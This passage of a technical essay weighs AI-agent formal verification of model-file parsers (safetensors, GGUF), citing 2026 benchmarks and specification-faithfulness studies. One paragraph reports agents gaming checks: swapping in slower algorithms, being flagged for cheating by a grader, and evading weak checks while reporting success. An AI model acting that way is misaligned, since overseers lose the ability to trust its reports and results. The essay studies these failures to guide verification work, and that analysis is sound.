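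Proof attempts also expose bugs. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), an agent got stuck verifying a Rust function that writes out a long result over several calls. If a call began in the middle of an eight-byte block, the function copied the next blocks to the start of the output instead of the current position, overwriting bytes it had just written. A single call never triggers the bug, so simple tests would miss it. The agent drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

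Larger programs are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total, and allowed 90 minutes for each project. In one version of the test, the agents had to write both the code and the proofs, and in the other they received working code and had to write only the proofs. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification.

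| Model | Solved, code and proofs | Solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

None of the models solved ten of the projects in either version, but GPT-5.5 at very high effort proved 87% of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code. Stronger models have come out since, and a parser for safetensors or GGUF would be smaller than many of these projects, so proofs are unlikely to be the main obstacle for long.

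However, the agents need watching. In five cases they replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specification. An agent could do the same to a parser unless somebody also measures its speed. Vero's grader rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's remaining failures as cheating. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software, including TLS 1.3 and a parser for the certificates that identify websites. Supervising them took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand, but where the checks were weak, the agent tried to get around them and reported success. The proof tool also missed some defects, which people found by testing the software against known answers and other programs, or by reading the specifications.

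### Why proofs become cheap first

An agent can fail at a proof repeatedly without doing harm, because the proof checker rejects every wrong attempt. More computing power and better models therefore lead fairly directly to more proofs. No program can reject every wrong specification, because, as Lahiri points out, only the person who wanted the software can say whether a specification is right.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received a requirement and C code that violated it. Because the code is wrong, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. Stronger models wrote more specifications that the checker could process and more that made proofs fail, but these gains did not translate directly into specifications that matched the requirement. Many of the proof failures had unrelated causes, such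 as an error in the specification itself.

Mistakes in specifications tend to be omissions. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Claude's specifications contained few slips in logic but often left out a constraint, though better guidance cut such errors from ten per run to two. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which paired numbers must have no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only required that the numbers not both be even, so a program that pairs 3 with 6 would pass verification.

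Swamy's project has a similar case. Kruskal's algorithm finds the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The project's catalogue, which an AI compiled, lists only one proved property for it, that the result is a loop-free set of links from the network, which is also true of an empty set. Swamy estimates that people would have to check about 5,000 lines of specification, roughly as many as for Hyper-V.

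File formats are easier to check than most software, because anybody can produce example files. Lahiri proposes measuring whether a specification accepts correct examples and whether it rejects deliberately spoiled ones, and both measurements carry over well to file formats. For example, the 89-byte safetensors file from the section on model files has 24 bytes of data. The specification should reject the file if a tester changes the tensor's end position from 24 to 20 or adds a byte at the end, but should still accept it if the tester changes one of the weights. An agent can generate thousands of such changes, but a person has to decide whether the specification should accept or reject each type.

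Another method is to have two people or agents write specifications separately, then use Z3 to search for a file that the two specifications treat differently. Judging that one file is much easier for a maintainer than reading both specifications in full. The method can't find mistakes that both authors made, as Zhou and colleagues' comparison of mobile network parsers showed.

### What to pay for first

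A team with a limited budget has good reasons to start with something other than a verified parser. Replacing pickle with a data format would have removed about half of the SGLang flaws that CERT/CC published, without any proofs, and it has to come before a verified parser anyway. Adding keys to sockets mostly takes configuration and a small amount of code. Running every loader, not just the image decoders, in a separate process with few privileges limits the damage from any bug.

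Fuzzing now takes little effort as well. The attack on lean-zip took one person and one agent a weekend, and the same method would work on a GGUF loader. By contrast, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* names missing tools and high costs as barriers to verification. Both apply here, because 3D can't yet describe a whole GGUF file and a specialist's time is expensive.

The case for verifying parsers now starts with the problems these measures don't solve. Fixing unchecked fields one at a time has not made llama.cpp's RPC server safe, and keys don't protect users who choose to download a GGUF file that turns out to be malicious. Attackers can run the same fuzzing agents as defenders and need only one bug that the defenders missed, whereas a proof rules out the whole class of error.

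A team loses little by postponing the proofs, which will probably be easier to write next year. But the specification may become harder to write, because every month brings new element types, new loaders and more files that depend on undocumented behaviour. In 2023, when the safetensors format was six months old, Hugging Face was able to forbid extra data at the end of files. A similar change to a format with millions of files would be much harder.

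That is a reason to write the specification early and use it to test the existing loader, even if the proof comes much later.
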